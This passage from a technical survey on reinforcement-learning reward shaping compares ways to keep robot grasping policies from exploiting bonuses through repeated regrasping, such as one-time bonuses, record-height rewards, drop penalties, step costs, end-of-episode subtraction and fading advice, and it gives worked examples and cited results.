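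Petrenko and colleagues used 300 only as a starting value. They trained populations of 8 to 32 agents at once and ranked them every 20 million steps by how precisely they could place the object and how many times in a row they succeeded. An agent that only got better at collecting bonuses would not have moved up. After each ranking, copies of agents from the top 30% replaced the bottom 30%, and the program randomly changed the reward weights and learning settings of these copies and of the middle 40%.

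In one run with two arms, the best agent ended with a lifting bonus of 414.4 and a success reward of 1,322.7. Both had risen by about a third, so the bonus was still roughly 30% of the success reward. The experiments did not vary the bonus alone, so they don't show that 30% is the best proportion.

The best agent in their largest experiment sometimes put the object back on the table, turned it and picked it up again. This was slower than turning it in the hand but less likely to end in a drop. The second pickup should earn no further lifting bonus, so the agent probably did this to complete the task. If the agent could earn the bonus repeatedly, it would be hard to tell whether it was picking the object up again for the task or for the bonus.

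A one-time bonus is a good choice when every sensible solution includes the grasp, because the bonus then adds nearly the same amount to each solution's total reward. After a drop, however, only the task reward encourages the robot to try again.

### Record-height rewards

A record-height reward counts only new height, as in the lift reward of Nouri and colleagues:

r = 500 × max(0, z − z_max) × contact + 5 × success

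where z is the cube's height in metres and z_max is its highest point so far in the episode. Contact is 1 while a finger pad touches the cube and 0 otherwise, and success is 1 when the cube reaches the target height.

This rule replaced a reward for absolute height, under which the robot had learned to hover. With the same weight of 500, holding the cube at 5 cm would have earned 25 per step, five times the success bonus. The new rule works like a series of one-time bonuses of 0.5, one for each new millimetre of height.

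Petrenko and colleagues apply the same idea to distance. Their policy earns reward only when the hand gets closer to the object, or the lifted object gets closer to its target, than at any earlier point in the attempt. They point out that the total reward then has a fixed maximum, so the robot can't gain by waiting just short of the goal.

Nouri and colleagues trained their lifting skill 15 times, for about 16,000 steps each, and it succeeded 98.7% of the time on average. In tests of the whole sequence, 392 of 450 attempts reached the lifting stage, and only 6 of those failed there. These results show that a robot can learn from a record-height reward, but there are no figures for the absolute-height version, so we can't tell how much the change helped. The skill was also fairly easy, because it started with the cube in a closed gripper that the policy could not open.

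The main drawback of a record-height reward is that it gives the robot no guidance when it repeats a lift after a drop. Suppose the robot lifts the cube to 6 cm, earning a reward of 30, and then drops it. On the next lift, it earns nothing until the cube passes 6 cm, even though it has just failed to complete that part of the lift safely. A potential-based reward would have penalized the drop and rewarded the second lift.

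The robot also keeps its earlier reward when it drops the cube. At 9 cm it has earned 45, and success would add only 10 more, so most of the reward no longer depends on a secure grip.

As with a one-time bonus, the policy should observe the record. Petrenko and colleagues include the closest distances reached so far in the policy's input. The state that Nouri and colleagues describe contains the cube's position but not its previous maximum height, so when the cube is at 3 cm, the policy can't tell whether lifting it another centimetre will earn 5 or nothing. This probably mattered little in their experiment because lifting rarely failed. Record-height rewards suit short, continuous movements like this one but are less suitable when the robot must learn to recover from drops.

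### Drop penalties

A matched drop penalty takes back the grasp bonus when the robot lets go. It is almost the same as a potential of 1 for holding the block:

| Event | Bonus and matched penalty | Exact potential, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 | 0.99 |
| Each step of holding | 0 | −0.01 |
| Release | −1 | −1 |

The plain version omits γ, so the robot still gains slightly by delaying the penalty. The designer can remove this gain without penalizing each step of holding by making the penalty grow with the time since the grasp. If the robot lets go m steps after the grasp, the penalty that exactly removes the gain is 1/γ^m, which is 1.05 after 5 steps and 1.83 after 60.

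*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) shows that Generalized Reward Matching lets the designer take back each bonus at any point after the robot earns it, either all at once or over several steps.

The natural time to deduct a grasp bonus is when the robot releases the block or, if it never lets go, at the last step of the episode. The deduction grows with the time since the grasp to offset discounting, so releasing later doesn't change the discounted total. The potential instead subtracts this growth at every step, so the remaining deduction is always 1 while the robot holds the block, and the policy doesn't need to know when the grasp began.

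A penalty larger than the bonus can discourage grasping early in training, when the robot drops almost everything it picks up. Suppose the penalty is 2 and, in nine out of ten grasps, the robot drops the block after five steps. The average grasp then earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 × 0.951, or about −0.71, so the robot may learn to avoid the block before it learns to hold on to it.

Even a matched penalty can discourage the next stage. For example, a robot that already holds the block can keep holding it for no reward, or try to finish and risk dropping it out of reach after 30 steps. Success is worth 5.47 and a drop loses 0.74, so trying is better than holding only if the robot succeeds more than about 12% of the time. With the exact potential, trying is better at any chance of success.

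Petrenko and colleagues warn that a policy could become similarly cautious even without a separate drop penalty. If it could earn the target reward before lifting the object, it might slide the object to the edge of the table nearest the target and stop trying to pick it up, to avoid the risk of dropping it. They therefore start the target reward only after the lift.

A plain drop penalty is a useful quick fix for existing code. But a program that can detect both grasps and releases can usually compute the potential too, so there is seldom a good reason to keep approximating it with a drop penalty. If a drop does real harm, for example because the object is fragile, the task reward should include a penalty for it.

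### Large step costs

An older remedy makes every step so expensive that the robot can't earn a positive reward until it finishes. Breyer, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated gripper to pick up objects and lift them 10 cm. Success earned 10. On every other step, the reward was

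r = grasp × (1 + 1000·Δh) − (1 + 1000·Δh_max)

where grasp is 1 while the gripper holds something and 0 otherwise, Δh is the change in the gripper's height and Δh_max is the largest change possible in one step. The gripper could move up to 1 cm per step, so with heights in metres the cost is 11:

| Step | Bonus | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an object by 1 cm | 11 | −11 | 0 |
| Hold it still | 1 | −11 | −10 |
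| Move with an empty gripper | 0 | −11 | −11 |

Breyer and colleagues chose the per-step penalty to make the robot finish quickly, but it also keeps the robot from gaining reward by repeatedly lifting and dropping an object. The bonus depends on the gripper's own movement and applies only while the gripper holds something. Without the penalty, the robot could lift an object 9 cm, drop it and lower the empty gripper without losing any reward. Each lift would earn 99, almost ten times the success reward. With the penalty, the robot earns nothing on the way up and loses 11 per step on the way down.

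Removing a loop does not require such a large per-step penalty. In the running example, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to cancel the loop's undiscounted gain, but making the reward at every unfinished step zero or negative requires a penalty of 1. After the first grasp, finishing would then be worth about −39 and endless regrasping about −90. But if a drop ended the episode, the robot could again escape the penalty by dropping the block at once, losing only about 1. Breyer and colleagues avoided this problem because their episodes ended only on success or after 150 steps.

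Three of their five training runs with this reward failed altogether, and the best model picked up single objects in 74% of simulated tests. Adding a curriculum, in which training starts with easy versions of the task, raised success to 94%. As the robot improved, the area containing the objects grew from 2 to 20 cm across and the required lift from 1 to 10 cm. A reward for success alone, minus 0.1 per step, did about as well in simulation, at 96%, but worse on a real robot, at 75% compared with 85% for the first reward.

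None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the large step cost, but they suggest that a designer who can vary the starting position and lift height may not need a grasp bonus, which removes the source of the reward cycle. But the curriculum has to make success reachable from the start. When the researchers required a 10 cm lift throughout training, every run with the success-only reward failed.

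### Subtracting the bonuses at the end

Another approach lets the robot keep its bonuses until the last step of the episode, then takes them back. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) used it for grid-world agents that follow written instructions, such as putting a ball next to a key. An agent earns a bonus for each simpler instruction it completes along the way, such as going to the ball. It can earn each bonus only once per episode, to prevent cycles like the bicycle's.

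When the agent succeeds, the program subtracts all earlier bonuses from the final reward, after correcting them for discounting. In the running example, a robot that earned a bonus of 1 at step 0 and succeeds at step 60 loses 1/0.547, or 1.83, so its final reward is 8.17 instead of 10. Its total return is 5.47, the same as without the bonus.

Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Subtracting them there too would give every failure a return of 0, and Mirchandani and colleagues wanted the agent to learn from partial progress. To keep failure from beating success, they limit the size of each bonus λ:

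λ < γ^H·R / M

Here H is the time limit, R is the reward for succeeding at that time limit and M is the number of possible subtasks. In one of their tasks, where H is 128 steps, R is 2 and M is 36, the bonus is only about 0.015. They recommend using knowledge of the task to relax the limit on the bonus, since a shorter expected solution or fewer available subtasks allows a larger and more helpful bonus.

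Their proof compares successful episodes with unsuccessful ones, but doesn't cover choices between methods that may each fail by chance. If pushing the block and carrying it, worth 5.47 and 4.95 in the earlier example, each fail half the time, their values fall to 2.74 and 2.48. With a grasp bonus of 1 at step 5, failed carries still earn 0.95, which raises the value of carrying to 2.95 and makes it the better method. This happens even though the bonus is within the limit of 1.34 for a single subtask and a 200-step episode. This reward method is therefore safer in a predictable grid than for a robot whose grasps sometimes slip.

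ELLA learned faster than an unshaped learner on most of its six tasks, but gained little when the subtasks were nearly as hard as the whole task or the instructions were very varied. It also depended on a detector to recognize completed subtasks. When the researchers trained this detector on only 100 examples, it was right 66% of the time and the noisy bonuses ruined learning. A grasp detector that often fires by mistake could do similar damage.

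In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) subtract the bonuses at the end of every episode, including failed ones. They prove that this preserves the optimal policies if each bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. The method can therefore handle bonuses that can't be written as a fixed potential of the physical state, such as a reward for visiting places the agent has rarely seen during the episode.

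The drawback is a very large penalty on the last step. In the running example, a robot that regrasped for all 200 steps would lose nearly 70 there. The learner may at first assign low value to the actions near the end, even if the robot had almost reached the goal. To reduce this effect, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average recent bonus from each new one, so that the ordinary rewards and the last correction both average about zero.

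They tested the method in a grid where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the largest exploration bonus, the version with averaging converged after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the uncorrected bonus. Its solutions were also shorter, at 51 steps instead of 62. The version without averaging never learned the task. With a small bonus, the uncorrected version learned slightly faster than the corrected one, but its final solutions were a little longer.

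The correction grows exponentially with episode length. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the method never earned any game reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes. A newer method from the same work corrects the reward during the episode instead, and according to Bahrpeyma, it keeps the benefit of the exploration bonus in that game. For a simple grasp bonus, a potential avoids this problem by making small corrections at every step.

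### Translating or fading an arbitrary bonus

Sometimes a designer can say which actions look promising but can't assign a value to each state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to translate such bonuses into potentials automatically. Their learner keeps a second set of value estimates, Φ, trained on the bonus with its sign reversed. If B is the bonus, these estimates should come to satisfy

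Φ(now) = −B + γΦ(next)

on average. Rearranging this gives γΦ(next) − Φ(now) = B, so the potential difference reproduces the bonus.

The test used a 20 by 20 grid with a bonus for every move right or down, towards the goal. A learner that received the bonus directly found a reward cycle and got worse over 100 episodes. With the translated bonus, the learner reached the goal and learned faster than one without any bonus.

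However, if the translated shaping reward ends up equal to an entry bonus, dropping and regrasping must earn as much reward as before. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the 2015 proof. The learned potential Φ depends on the action as well as the state, so it can change which action looks best. To recover the original policy, the learner has to add the current Φ back when it chooses an action. The proof used the initial Φ instead, which was zero, so no correction seemed necessary.

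In a grid of four squares, Behboudian and colleagues rewarded a learner for moving away from the goal. With the original translation, the learner failed to find the best route. With the corrected version, it found the route, but it learned more slowly than an unshaped learner even when the advice was good. They explain that Φ keeps changing, so the value the learner adds back no longer matches the value that shaped its earlier rewards.

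Their alternative does not change the task reward. The learner estimates the value of the advice separately, uses that estimate to influence its choice of action, and gradually reduces the estimate's weight to zero, after which the task reward alone determines the policy. The method worked with both good and bad advice in the small grid, and sped up learning with good advice in the larger grid and a pole-balancing task.

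Fading allows some looping early on, and the designer has to decide how long the fade should last. In the four-square grid, the best schedule lasted 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, but a designer may not know which kind they have. A robot also needs enough exploration left after the fade to replace any habit of regrasping.

### Choosing a fix

An exact potential is the best default when the designer can compute one. The alternatives are most useful in the following cases:

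| Fix | Effect on regrasping | Main drawback | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact potential | No net gain | Needs correct discounting and last steps | The code can assign a value to each state |
| One-time bonus | No reward after the first grasp | May favour an unnecessary grasp, by at most b | Every good solution includes a grasp |
| Record-height reward | No reward below the old maximum | No guidance when relifting after a slip | The lift is short and slips are rare |
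| Matched drop penalty | Only a small gain remains | May discourage risky but useful attempts | Existing code needs a quick repair |
| Step cost | A loss, if the cost is high enough | Rewards haste and early endings | Speed matters and failure can't end the episode |
| Subtraction at the end | Cancels the bonuses, but ELLA leaves them in failures | Large last penalty | Bonuses depend on past events and episodes are short |
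| Fading advice | The incentive disappears over time | The right schedule is hard to know | The designer can't express the advice as a potential |
| Curriculum without a bonus | No bonus to collect | Needs easy versions of the task | The designer controls starting positions and goals |
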